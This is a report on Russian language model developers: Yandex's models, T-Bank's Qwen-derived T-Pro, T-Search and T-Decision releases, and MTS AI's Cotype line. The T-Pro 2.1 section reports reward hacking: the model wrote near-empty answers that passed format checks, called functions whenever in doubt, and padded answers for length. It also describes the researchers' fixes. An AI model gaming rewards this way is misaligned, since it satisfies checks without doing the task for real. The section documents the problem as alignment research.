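# Yandex and other Russian language model developers: T-Bank, MTS AI and AIRI

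## Yandex: training from scratch and building on open models

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and a model can have hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it. The state-controlled Russian bank Sber makes one prominent family of these models, GigaChat, whose 2026 member *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* has 432 billion weights.

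Four other organisations in Russia build or study language models. Yandex runs a search engine and the voice assistant Alice. T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff, adapts Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and publishes the results. MTS AI, now MWS AI, belongs to the telecoms group MTS and sells models to companies. AIRI is the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Moscow. Their models differ most in where the weights came from. In 2025, Yandex released both a model it trained from scratch and one that started from Qwen's weights.

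### Three routes to a Russian model

Training has two phases. The first, pretraining, is long and costly. The model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks up most of its knowledge. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to produce some kinds of answers rather than others. A developer can start at any of three points in this process.

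Training from scratch means starting pretraining from random weights. The developer chooses the model's size, architecture, mix of texts, licence and tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Yandex trained each of its recent models of this kind on 15 to 18 trillion tokens, and collecting good tokens takes a lot of computation. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex's technical report on its newest large model, Lialikova, Taekina, Volotova and colleagues (2026) estimate that running their best document filter over the whole web corpus would have taken more than 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time, so they first ran filters that need less computation. In *GigaChat Family*, Sber's GigaChat team (2025) likewise says that the resources needed to build Russian models hold progress back.

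A developer can instead initialise from open weights, which means downloading a model that someone else has published and continuing its pretraining, here mostly on Russian text. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to its own paper, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, and a developer who starts from them gets the benefit of that training for free. The amount of further training varies widely, from 40 billion tokens in one pretraining stage of T-Bank's *T-pro-it-1.0* to several trillion in Yandex's flagship. The developer also has to accept the original architecture, the sizes the maker chose to publish, and training text that nobody outside the maker can inspect. The Stanford assessors gave Alibaba zero for disclosing how it acquires its data. The developer can keep using a downloaded model, but will get a better one from the same maker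 only if the maker chooses to publish again.

The cheapest option is to post-train an existing model without further pretraining. For scale, T-Bank's post-training used 1 billion tokens for instruction-following and another 1 billion for preferences. Post-training gives control over tone, format and what the model refuses, but it is a poor way to add knowledge. Lialikova and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others, who found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly at this stage and that training them on new facts can make them hallucinate more.

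Many developers report their models' scores on MERA, a Russian-language benchmark run by Russia's AI Alliance. Its tasks cover science, the national school-leaving exam, arithmetic, logic and hate speech recognition, among other things. MERA combines the task scores into one overall score and marks the tasks on which a model beats humans. MERA's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* (2026) shows an Alibaba model in ninth place with 0.795.

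### From YaLM-100B to Alice AI LLM

In June 2022 Yandex published YaLM-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The cloud provider immers.cloud says training took 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 cards, or about 1.25 million card-hours, and used 1.7 terabytes of text. Systems-analysis.ru's *YandexGPT (language model)* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use the weights commercially. Yandex then turned to a closed line of models, YandexGPT. It put the first version into Alice in May 2023 and later sold the successors through its cloud.

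Yandex released open weights again in early 2025 with YandexGPT 5 Lite, which has 8 billion parameters. The *Digest of models based on YandexGPT 5 Lite* describes two stages of pretraining. The first used 15 trillion tokens of Russian and English, about 60% of them from web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The second used 320 billion tokens of higher quality. Outside developers soon began post-training the model for their own purposes, though its licence was more restrictive than YaLM's. According to www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025), the instruction-following version was capped at 10 million output tokens a month, enough for a trial or a small service but not a busy one.

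The origin of the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro, which Yandex kept closed, remains uncertain. The product page, Yandex Cloud's *YandexGPT API*, advertises that the model beats its predecessor in 67% of cases but names no base model. LLM Reference, a catalogue of models, adds win rates of 54% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 64% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, but doesn't list the source of the weights either. The comparison with Qwen2.5 is only weak evidence that Yandex built Pro on a Qwen2.5 model, since any developer with a model of about that size might choose the same rival.

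Yandex's next flagship was Alice AI LLM, its most capable model in late 2025. *Alice, what's new?* (2025) presented it on 28 October 2025 as one of the models behind the company's renamed assistant. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex* describes the starting point only as "open-source model weights", but Lialikova and colleagues identify it as Qwen3-235B-A22B, an Alibaba model pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. Yandex kept the architecture and continued the pretraining on several trillion more tokens, with an emphasis on Russian. It then did post-training, including reinforcement learning.

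The quality of these commercial models is difficult to judge because the published evidence consists mostly of win rates. A win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer, so 50% means no difference. Astana Hub reports a 56% win rate for YandexGPT 5.1 Pro against GPT-4.1 in Yandex's internal blind comparisons in August 2025. www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026) gives the same figure for Alice AI LLM Flash, a cheaper model for businesses, against GPT-5.4 mini in May 2026, and 73% in dialogue. The 56% results are modest leads on tasks Yandex chose, and the second comparison is with a rival's small model.

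### Alice AI Foundation LLM

In September 2026 Yandex returned to training from scratch with two models. On 11 September it published Alice AI Search Pretrain, a compact model that combines an encoder, which reads and selects information, with a decoder, which generates the answer. A further-trained version already generates the AI answers in Yandex's search engine, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain* (2026). Ten days later Yandex released the larger and more general Alice AI Foundation LLM, which has 80 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 and without the monthly ceiling.

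Only about 3 billion of those parameters are active for any one token, and two articles misreported this. CNews, in *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026), gave the number of active parameters as 80 billion in its first line and corrected it in the next sentence. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*, wrote that the model has half as many active parameters as its American and Chinese rivals, but it has about a quarter as many.

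The model is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary model, most layers apply all their parameters to every token. In this one, each of those layers holds 512 small networks, called experts, and a routing step selects ten of them for each token. One further expert processes every token. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. This model has 3 billion active parameters, so it needs about 6 billion operations per token. If all 80 billion were active, as the CNews line stated, it would need 160 billion, and a 500-token answer would take 80 trillion operations instead of 3 trillion. The older flagship, with 22 billion active parameters, needs 44 billion per token. The computer must still hold all 80 billion parameters in memory, which takes 160 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, or about 40 if they are compressed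 to half a byte. Within days, developers were adapting the model to run on Apple devices, according to Монахова in *Alice AI от Яндекса вошла в число главных мировых релизов недели*.

Pretraining ran in four stages and used just over 18 trillion tokens. The first stage covered 17.5 trillion. The next two, of 50 and 240 billion tokens, extended the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to 256,000. The last stage, of 280 billion tokens, focused on worked reasoning and records of software agents using tools. The whole project, including rebuilding the corpus, took about six months.

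According to Sputnik's *俄Yandex互聯網公司開發出大語言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026), Yandex told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the model contains no foreign third-party components. This is accurate for the weights, but parts of the design come from Chinese research. Three quarters of the attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory of the preceding text instead of one that grows with every token. The routing method comes from DeepSeek, and Yandex's experiments began from the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which has the same 80 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. All of this research is published and free for anyone to use, so nobody can cut off Yandex's access to it.

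Yandex's main contribution was data. Its researchers trained four versions on 2 trillion tokens each, changing one thing at a time. The average score over 13 measures rose from 63.0 to 67.0 with the new corpus, to 68.6 with the new architecture and to 69.1 with better training settings. The corpus accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain. It draws on the crawl behind Yandex's search engine, which few other Russian developers could match.

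Lialikova and colleagues compare the finished model with four open models and with the base version of Yandex's closed Alice AI LLM. The table shows some of their results, in per cent. It omits the Chinese open model GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which scores lower than the new model on every test except TriviaQA.

| Test | Designed by | Alice AI Foundation | Alice AI LLM | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Nemotron-3-Super-120B-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
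|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Parameters, total / active (billions)* | | 80 / 3 | 235 / 22 | 35 / 3 | 120 / 12 | 284 / 13 |
| WikiWebFacts (facts, Russian) | Yandex | 86.5 | 86.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 | 83.2 |
| HardMultiQA (harder facts, Russian) | Yandex | 67.9 | 65.9 | 47.2 | 54.5 | 65.4 |
| ExpertFactsQA Law (Russian) | Yandex | 49.6 | 46.5 | 27.9 | 24.3 | 40.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts, English) | others | 79.0 | 84.0 | 71.4 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
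| MMLU-Pro (academic, English) | others | 66.8 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | others | 91.1 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 80.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | others | 50.5 | 15.4 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
| LongMemEval (long dialogues) | others | 64.6 | 31.4 | 55.6 | 64.8 | 68.0 |

The new model beats the Qwen model on 19 of the 20 tests, Nvidia's Nemotron on 15, DeepSeek on 14 with one tie, and Yandex's older model, Alice AI LLM, on 16. Some of these wins are by a tenth of a point, but the results are strong for a model with a quarter of the active parameters of Nemotron or DeepSeek. The improvement over Alice AI LLM in mathematics and programming is very large.

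Yandex's lead in factual knowledge should be treated with more caution. The company reports first place on eight of ten tests of factual, school and expert knowledge, but it designed at least eight of the ten itself, including WikiWebFacts and HardMultiQA. For WikiWebFacts, its staff took encyclopedia articles that often appear in Yandex search results, had a language model write questions from them, and added questions based on common search queries. Human annotators checked both sets. For HardMultiQA, editors wrote new questions on topics people ask Alice about. Some have an unstated number of correct options, and others ask for a list or for the error in a passage. Editors could make a question harder if every model answered it correctly.

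Yandex had good reason to write its own tests, because translated American trivia is a poor measure of what a model knows about the subjects that interest Russians. But the training corpus also favours pages that Yandex Search returns to its users, so the tests and the corpus favour the same topics. Yandex removed benchmark material from the training data and published both tests with their grading rules, so others can at least check them. On TriviaQA, an English test that Yandex did not write, the model scores more than ten points below Nemotron and DeepSeek and five below Yandex's older model. The model's advantage in factual knowledge looks real for Russian subjects but does not extend beyond them.

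The model's most striking mathematics scores are measured differently, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. By this measure it scores 96.7% on the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, level with the Qwen model. On the February 2026 HMMT, another competition, it scores 96.9%, against 87.9% for the Qwen model and 66.7% for Nemotron. DeepSeek is missing from this comparison because its base model scored near zero without example solutions to imitate. Before the last training stage, the AIME score was 33.3%. The researchers also gave the versions from before and after that stage the same post-training and compared them on single attempts. The later version was ahead by only 3.8 points on HMMT and 6.6 on competitive programming. The stage did improve the model, but much of the gain from 33% to 97% disappears once both versions have had some post-training.

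During development, the model was weak at agent work, which means completing a task through a long series of tool calls. On an internal set of 600 such tasks, an early version scored 48.3%, compared with 80.1% for the Chinese model GLM-5 and 77.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking. The researchers admit that some of the tasks were faulty, and the final model had more training in agent work, so the gap may have narrowed.

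### Why a firm that can train from scratch borrowed

Yandex probably turned to Qwen to save computation. It already had the skill to train its own models, having pretrained a 100-billion-parameter model in 2022 and YandexGPT 5 Lite by early 2025. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 36 trillion tokens, took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which Alibaba paid for. The same calculation gives 3.3 × 10²³ for Alice AI Foundation, nearly fifteen times less. Even YandexGPT 5 Lite took more than Alice AI Foundation, about 7.4 × 10²³, because all of its 8 billion parameters are active for every token.

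By the same arithmetic, continued pretraining of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model takes about 1.3 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens. Beyond two and a half trillion tokens, adapting Qwen takes more computation than training the September model from scratch. Building on Qwen gave Yandex a much bigger flagship than it could have pretrained for the same money, but the flagship was still expensive.

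Methods for adapting open models did not always transfer directly to training from scratch. While adapting Qwen, Yandex's researchers raised factual scores by rewriting useful web pages in several styles, so that each fact appeared in varied wording. In the much longer from-scratch runs, the gain disappeared at first. The researchers attributed this to each fact making up a smaller share of the text, and they recovered the gain only by rewriting far more pages.

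The September release shows that Yandex can pretrain a modern sparse model that performs comparably to open models of similar or somewhat larger size, and anyone may now build on it instead of starting from a Chinese model. It has had less effect on Yandex's own products so far. The release is a base model, which needs post-training before it can serve as an assistant, and Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026) describes it as an experimental version on which Yandex is testing designs for a future "unified reasoning model". Yandex's flagship is still Alice AI LLM, which is derived from Qwen. Training a replacement of the same size from scratch, with 22 billion active parameters and the same 18 trillion tokens, would take about seven times as much computation as the September model. Yandex has not disclosed what the September model cost, so outsiders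 cannot judge how far such a replacement would exceed its budget.

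## T-Bank: T-Lite, T-Pro and the models that followed

Every language model in T-Bank's main line starts from weights that another developer pretrained, almost always those of a Qwen model. T-Bank's parent group, T-Technologies, publishes under the name T-Tech. In autumn 2026, T-Tech's page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers share open models, listed 25 models and 14 datasets, though several of the models are compressed copies of others.

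### Why a bank trains and publishes models

A bank cannot freely send its data to an outside company's servers, so it has to run language models on its own machines. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) describes the result at T-Bank, where more than 200 internal applications shared one pool of graphics processors, each team chose its own model, and old models stayed in service when new ones arrived. A compact model that handles Russian well saves the bank money even if nobody else uses it.

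That explains why T-Bank trains models but not why it publishes them. The closest thing to a stated motive is in the Hugging Face profile of Anatolii Potapov, who supervises the language model team. He sums up the aim as "Russian Mistral", after the French company known for its open-weight models. Publishing also discloses little, because the bank can train a public version without its internal data. Outside use looks modest so far. T-Pro 2.0, the best-known model, had about 2,200 downloads in a month.

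### From T-Lite to T-Pro 1.0

The first model, *T-lite-0.1*, appeared in mid-2024 under Potapov's personal account. It had undergone continued pretraining on Russian and, according to its card, needed further fine-tuning before use as an assistant. The upload is tagged "llama", so the model was probably based on one of Meta's Llama models. The bank then moved to Qwen.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Starting weights | Main addition |
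|---|---|---|---|
| T-Lite 1.0 | 7.6 | Qwen2.5 | Russian text |
| T-Pro 1.0 | 32 | Qwen2.5-32B | Russian text |
| T-Pro 2.0 | 32 | Qwen3-32B | new tokenizer, Russian instructions, faster decoding |
| T-Lite 2.1 | 8 | Qwen3 | use of software tools |
| T-Pro 2.1 | 32 | Qwen3-32B | strict instructions, use of software tools |
| T-Search | 35 (3 active) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | search in several rounds |
| T-Decision-1 | 0.8 to 27 | Qwen3.8 (largest version) | choice among given options |

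T-Pro 1.0 came out in December 2024. T-Bank continued its pretraining on 100 billion tokens of mostly Russian web pages, books and code, followed by the 40-billion-token stage and post-training. The bank included English text because a model trained on only one language tends to lose some of its ability in others. According to *T-pro-it-1.0*, the model scored 0.629 on MERA, against 0.578 for Alibaba's instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B and 0.642 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On Arena-Hard-Ru, where a judge model compares answers to difficult Russian prompts, T-Pro scored 90.2 against 74.5 for Alibaba's model. It did slightly worse than Alibaba's model on one of the two programming tests, scoring 0.805 against 0.825. *T-lite-it-1.0* describes the same training process for the smaller model.

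### How T-Bank built T-Pro 2.0

T-Pro 2.0 followed in July 2025. The paper documenting it, *T-pro 2.0* (Stoianov et al., 2025), appeared the next year at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics.

The researchers began with the tokenizer. Qwen3's vocabulary has few long pieces of Cyrillic, so the model splits most Russian words into three or more tokens, and each token requires another step of computation. The researchers replaced 34,000 rarely used tokens with Cyrillic ones, keeping the vocabulary the same size. They protected Latin tokens, punctuation and very short units, so most of the removed tokens came from other scripts.

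The new tokens came from a pool of 35,700 candidates in four existing tokenizers. A tokenizer of this type builds long tokens by repeatedly merging shorter ones, so it can't produce a token if any merge along the way is missing. The researchers added missing merges in four passes, until about 95% of the candidates could be produced. On Russian Wikipedia, the average fell from 3.12 tokens per word to 2.38, and the share of words encoded in at most two tokens rose from 38% to 60%. English stayed at 1.68 tokens per word.

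Changing the tokenizer could have damaged the model, because its weights had been trained on the old tokens. To check, the researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in their tokenizer. The one with the new tokenizer scored 0.574 on MERA and the other 0.560. Nearly all of that difference comes from one programming task, and without it the two models score about the same. The test supports the researchers' claim that the new tokenizer does no harm, but gives little reason to think the new tokenizer makes the model more capable.

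T-Bank then trained the model on another 40 billion tokens, about a nine-hundredth of what Alibaba had used for pretraining. Russian made up 49% of the text and English 36%. All of it was formatted as instructions and responses, which is unusual at this stage. A version also trained on ordinary web pages and code did worse on most of the mathematics and reasoning tests. It scored 0.60 on a Russian translation of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 0.67 for the instruction-only version.

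For fine-tuning, the researchers reduced 14 million public instructions to 468,000, balanced by subject and difficulty. They used Qwen3-235B-A22B or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to generate eight answers to each instruction. They then selected among the answers using a reward model, a retrained Qwen3-32B that gives each answer a single quality score.

The team chose another 30,000 examples to teach T-Pro to write out its reasoning. The large teacher model and the half-trained T-Pro each attempted every problem eight times. The team kept the problems on which the teacher did moderately better, because T-Pro had little to learn from those with close scores, and those with a large gap were too hard for it.

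The last stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO). T-Pro generated 16 answers to each of 100,000 instructions, and the reward model identified the best and the worst. DPO then adjusted the weights to make the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, relative to the model before this stage. Because the bad examples were T-Pro's own answers, the training addressed mistakes the model actually makes.

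Fine-tuning took nine hours and preference tuning 28, both on 32 Nvidia H100 cards. Excluding the 40-billion-token stage, that is about 1,200 card-hours, or a thousandth of what Yandex's YaLM-100B needed on older cards. A bank can afford this, but the recipe relies heavily on Chinese models, which provided the starting weights and also generated the answers T-Pro learned from.

Users can set T-Pro 2.0 to answer directly or to write out its reasoning first, which takes longer but helps with hard problems. immers.cloud calls it the first Russian-developed model with this setting, although Qwen3-32B already had it. On WildChat Hard Ru, a set of real users' requests in Russian, however, T-Pro 2.0 scored higher when it answered directly (76.4) than when it reasoned first (72.6).

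### Faster answers

Speculative decoding can speed up a large language model by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. This can save time because a model normally generates one token at a time, and the processor has to read all the weights from memory for each one, while checking several proposed tokens together takes hardly longer than generating one. The checking rule ensures that the text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

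T-Bank used a version of this method called EAGLE. Its draft model has a single layer and about half a billion parameters, and it uses the large model's internal state as well as the text. The large model advanced an average of 3.4 tokens per pass, but because drafting and checking also take time, the measured speedup in direct mode was 1.85 times. The speedup is greatest for predictable text. On a Russian version of the MMLU-Pro exam, decoding was 2.06 times as fast for mathematics questions and 1.51 times as fast for law.

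The two savings multiply, because the tokenizer reduces the number of tokens and EAGLE reduces the time for each. Take an answer of 200 Russian words:

- With Qwen3's tokenizer it needs 200 × 3.12 = 624 tokens. At about 108 tokens per second, the speed that the researchers measured without EAGLE, this takes 5.8 seconds.
- With T-Pro's tokenizer it needs 200 × 2.38 = 476 tokens, or 4.4 seconds.
- With EAGLE as well, the time falls to 4.4 / 1.85 = 2.4 seconds.

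The answer arrives about 2.4 times as fast. Wikipedia has many rare words and names, so it exaggerates the new tokenizer's advantage. On T-Bank's own instruction data, the averages are 2.70 and 2.26 tokens per word, and the combined gain is 2.2 times. Only the tokenizer's part of the gain is specific to T-Pro, since anyone could train a draft model for the original Qwen. The speeds were also measured on a machine that handled one request at a time. The gain from EAGLE is usually smaller on a busy server, where the processor has less spare capacity to check guesses.

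### What the adaptation added

The table compares T-Bank's model with the unmodified Qwen3-32B to show what T-Bank's work achieved. Scores are in per cent, and both models are in reasoning mode wherever the test allows it.

| Test | T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MERA (general, Russian) | 66.0 | 58.2 |
| ruMMLU-Pro (academic, Russian) | 69.7 | 67.7 |
| Arena Hard Ru (dialogue) | 91.1 | 84.0 |
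| WildChat Hard Ru (dialogue) | 72.6 | 59.6 |
| T-Math (Russian olympiads) | 54.1 | 52.9 |
| ruAIME 2025 (mathematics, Russian) | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| ruGPQA Diamond (science, Russian) | 59.1 | 60.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, English) | 76.5 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, English) | 67.9 | 72.5 |

The large gains are in dialogue and on MERA. The dialogue scores may be somewhat inflated, because T-Pro was trained partly on DeepSeek-V3's answers and a later DeepSeek model did the scoring. The adaptation added almost nothing in reasoning. T-Pro 2.0 leads on four of eight Russian reasoning tests and trails on the other four, never by more than 2.6 points. Stoianov and colleagues write that the Russian training did not hurt the model's English. The drop of over four points on each AIME is little more than one problem out of 30 and could be chance, but the score fell in both years.

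The 2026 paper by Tsymboi and colleagues reports weaker results. In direct mode, T-Pro 2.0 scored below the unmodified Qwen on a Russian test of function calling, in which a model has to operate other software (47.5 against 54.0), and on a Russian test of following strict instructions (0.693 against 0.770). It also scored slightly lower on a sample of the bank's own requests (57.5 against 59.5). The researchers had not worked on tool use for version 2.0 and had warned that it might fall a little behind Qwen there. T-Pro 2.0 was better at conversation in Russian, but Qwen was at least as good for much of the bank's own work.

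The bank released the weights of T-Pro 2.0 and its draft model under Apache 2.0. T-Math, a set of 331 problems from Russian school olympiads between 1998 and 2025, has the same licence. All the answers are numerical, so a program can check them. The fine-tuning data, T-Wix, has about 500,000 examples and is released under ODC-By, which requires users to credit the source. The bank did not release some of the data for the other two training stages, so outsiders can use and modify the model but cannot reproduce it exactly.

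### T-Pro 2.1 and reward hacking

T-Bank built T-Pro 2.1 to correct these weaknesses. The paper about it is also useful as alignment research because it records how the model exploited flaws in its rewards, a behavior known as reward hacking.

The work began with an analysis of errors in the bank's own traffic. Failures to follow instructions or formats made up 37.9% of them. With tools, the model usually chose the right function but filled in its Russian arguments badly, and the much larger Qwen3-235B had the same problem. After a shared round of fine-tuning, the researchers made three copies of the model and trained each by reinforcement learning. In this method a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One copy specialised in instructions, one in function calling and one in general conversation. Each reward had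 a loophole:

- **Instructions.** A program checked whether the answer met formal requirements. The model learned to write very short, nearly empty answers that passed. The researchers added a penalty for any answer that passed the check but scored below the teacher model's average for quality.
- **Function calling.** The reward required an exact match with the correct response, and the model learned to call a function whenever it was in doubt. The researchers left the reward alone and changed the data, adding cases in which no available function was relevant.
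- **Conversation.** The reward model could be won over by length. The researchers compared each answer's length with that of the teacher's answer to the same prompt and reduced the reward for excess. They also held the model closer to its starting point.

The researchers then merged the three copies by combining their weights. When they trained a single model on all three rewards at once, the goals interfered with each other. That model scored 60.9 on Russian function calling, compared with 66.0 for the merged model, though it did slightly better on the bank's own requests. Joint training from a different starting point matched merging but required 1.7 times as much training.

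In direct mode, T-Pro 2.1 scored 69.6 on the bank's requests, compared with 59.5 for the unmodified Qwen3-32B and 65.8 for Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large. Qwen3-235B still did clearly better in long conversations and in searching internal documents. T-Pro 2.1 now handles 116 million requests a month, half the traffic on the bank's platform, and costs between a quarter and two fifths as much per token as Qwen3-235B. The public version, which the bank trained without internal data, scored 66.8 on the same requests and about the same as the internal version on public tests. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the method, which other companies can copy. *T-lite-it-2.1* describes a smaller model that also gained the ability to use tools.

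### T-Search

In 2026 T-Bank also began to publish models for single tasks. CNews' *Группа «Т-Технологии» представила открытую модель T-Search для многошагового поиска для бизнеса* (2026) reported the first of them, T-Search, on 17 July. T-Search finds the passages needed to answer a difficult question, and another model then writes the answer. It is meant for questions that take more than one search query, for example when a question describes a person without naming them and that person must be identified first.

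*T-Search* (Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that searches in up to five rounds. After each round, it saves the useful passages with a reason for each, notes which parts of the question remain open, and discards everything else. This keeps its input short, which helps because long transcripts full of irrelevant results tend to impair a model's judgement. The researchers generated 67,000 practice questions and removed those they could solve by shortcuts, such as answering from memory or searching for the whole question, which left about 40,000. They trained T-Search on example searches from the Chinese model GLM-5.1, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for the share of the necessary passages it found.

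Across seven tests, T-Search returned an average of 56.0% of the necessary passages in its top ten results, compared with 41.5% for its base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 54.0% for GLM-5.1. Combining three separate searches raised T-Search's figure to 61.3% but required more computation. All the models used the same search program, but only T-Search had been trained on it, which gave it an advantage. T-Bank also wrote three of the tests and translated two more. This does not seem to have inflated the result, because T-Search improved on its base more in the two English tests designed by others (22 and 15 points) than in the three T-Bank wrote (9 to 13 points). On TRuST, T-Bank's set of 324 handwritten Russian questions, T-Search beat its base by 10 points and GLM-5.1 by less than one.

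### T-Decision-1

T-Bank's newest release, T-Decision-1 (1 December 2026), selects from a list of options instead of writing text. It receives the list with a description of the task, and returns one option with the probability that it is correct. According to CNews' *Группа «Т-Технологии» представила открытые ИИ-модели нового класса T-Decision-1* (2026), a traditional classifier is fast but needs thousands of labelled examples for every new task. A general language model needs only a description, but the company pays for a long answer and then has to extract the decision from it. T-Technologies says T-Decision-1 reduces computation by a factor of two to five, with similar quality.

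The probability lets a company decide how much to automate. If a bank sorts customers' messages by department and sets the threshold at 0.9, a message that the model assigns to the card department with a probability of 0.97 goes there automatically, while one with a probability of 0.6 goes to an employee. A higher threshold means fewer mistakes but more work for staff. The method depends on accurate probabilities, so about nine in ten messages that receive 0.9 should be in the right place. If the model's probabilities are too high, errors will pass the threshold unnoticed.

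Other companies introduced similar models before T-Bank did. In the *Kommersant* article *«Т-Технологии» выложили в открытый доступ экономные модели*, Крупанин (2026) traces this class of model to Jev, which the American company TypeSafe released in September 2026 only as an online service. T-Technologies told the newspaper that it trained its own because its data had to stay in-house. Microsoft introduced a similar model in October, also built from Qwen weights, according to Открытые системы. Sber presented two on 30 November, a day before T-Bank.

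T-Decision-1 comes in five sizes, with 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all under Apache 2.0. The smallest handles 112 requests per second and the largest about six. T-Technologies tested them on its own T-Decision Index, which has 52 sets of tasks in Russian and 54 in English. In Russian, the largest model scored 74.3 out of 100, compared with 64.3 for the base Qwen3.8. Qwen had published the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 only in August. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 71.6, 0.36 points more than Copernicus-57B, the strongest outside model in the comparison. In English, the largest model was level with the best open models.

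The developers admit that they chose the tasks themselves and that a different choice could have changed the ranking. A few different tasks could reverse the lead over Copernicus-57B. The ten-point gain over Qwen3.8 is much less likely to be reversed, although its size would also depend on the tasks.

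## MTS AI and AIRI: a supplier to companies and a research institute

MTS AI sells language models that companies without engineers like T-Bank's can run on their own servers. In 2025 it changed its name to MWS AI, named after MTS Web Services, the part of the MTS group it now belongs to. It released its Cotype Pro 2 model under the old name but used the new one at the Finopolis 2025 forum.

### Why customers want their own servers

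Like T-Bank, a company that handles contracts, complaints or medical records may not want to send them to an outside developer's servers. MTS AI offers to install its language models on the customer's premises, according to their product page, *COTYPE*. The documents and the results of any further training on them then stay inside the customer's systems.

A supplier that sells models this way needs weights it can give to customers. It can't use OpenAI's closed models, which customers can only reach as an online service, but it can use an open-weight model if the licence allows commercial use. The customer also has to pay for the computer that runs the model, which favours compact models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one large graphics card, while Qwen3-235B takes up 470 gigabytes.

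Companies and government agencies used an early version of Cotype Pro, which could process about 20 pages at a time, in more than ten pilot projects, according to MTS AI. They used it to search internal documents, write technical instructions and summarise meetings. The company tested the second generation in real use for three months before releasing it. During the test, a bank used it to sort support requests, and MTS's events service used it to write event descriptions.

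### The Cotype models

The smallest model in the family, Cotype Nano, has 1.5 billion parameters and is free to download. MTS AI says it based the model on Qwen2.5 and trained it on instructions, code, mathematics and synthetic data. MTS AI's *Cotype-Nano-4bit*, a compressed copy on Hugging Face, has an Apache 2.0 licence.

Cotype Nano can run on a phone, but slowly. MTS AI measured 9.5 tokens per second on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 processor and about 190 on an Nvidia A100 card. At three tokens per Russian word, a 200-word answer takes about a minute on the phone and three seconds on the card. MTS AI also reports that the model scored highest in its size class on Ru Arena Hard, a test of answers to Russian prompts, though few developers were making Russian models that small.

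MTS AI also adapted Cotype Lite, a model with 8 billion parameters, to Tatar. It translated a set of Russian training data into Tatar, then had native speakers and specialists in Turkic languages check the data and the model's answers. The company offered to do the same for other regional languages of Russia. These languages have far less text online than Russian, so a developer would struggle to train a model on them alone.

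Cotype Pro 2, the main commercial model of 2025, was 40% faster than its predecessor. MTS AI published these scores for the two generations, in per cent:

| Task | Previous model | Cotype Pro 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 44 | 57 |
| General discussion | 55 | 64 |
| Summarising | 79 | 85 |
| Finding information | 81 | 86 |
| Creative writing | 61 | 65 |
| Classifying texts | 87 | 87 |

The model improved most at generating ideas and not at all at classification, one of the most common business uses. On another of the company's own tests, which checks whether answers are structured so that other software can read them, Cotype Pro 2 solved 94% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 93%. Even with 1,000 tasks, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. The company also placed the model among the top five Russian models on MERA, but that ranking leaves out foreign models that customers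 could install instead.

Cotype Pro 2 accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, which MTS AI equates to about 900,000 characters. That would be seven characters per token, or roughly one token per Russian word. For Cotype Nano, the company equated 32,000 tokens to 45 pages, which is about 2.5 characters per token at the standard Russian page of 1,800 characters. At that rate, 128,000 tokens would hold about 320,000 characters. Unless Cotype Pro 2 has an exceptionally efficient tokenizer, the advertised figure is nearly three times too high.

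In autumn 2025, MWS AI presented Cotype VL, a 32-billion-parameter model that can also process images, including printed and handwritten text, diagrams and screenshots. The company trained it on more than 150,000 documents, including contracts, receipts, medical tests and engineering drawings, and removed personal details from material taken from open sources. It also wrote a program that generates artificial examples modelled on real ones.

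The third generation handles text and images in the same model. CNews' *MWS AI выпустила ИИ-модель Cotype Pro 3 для решения многошаговых агентских задач* (2026) reported the release of Cotype Pro 3, with 27 billion parameters, and Cotype Light 3, with 9 billion, on 15 July. The company designed both for agent work.

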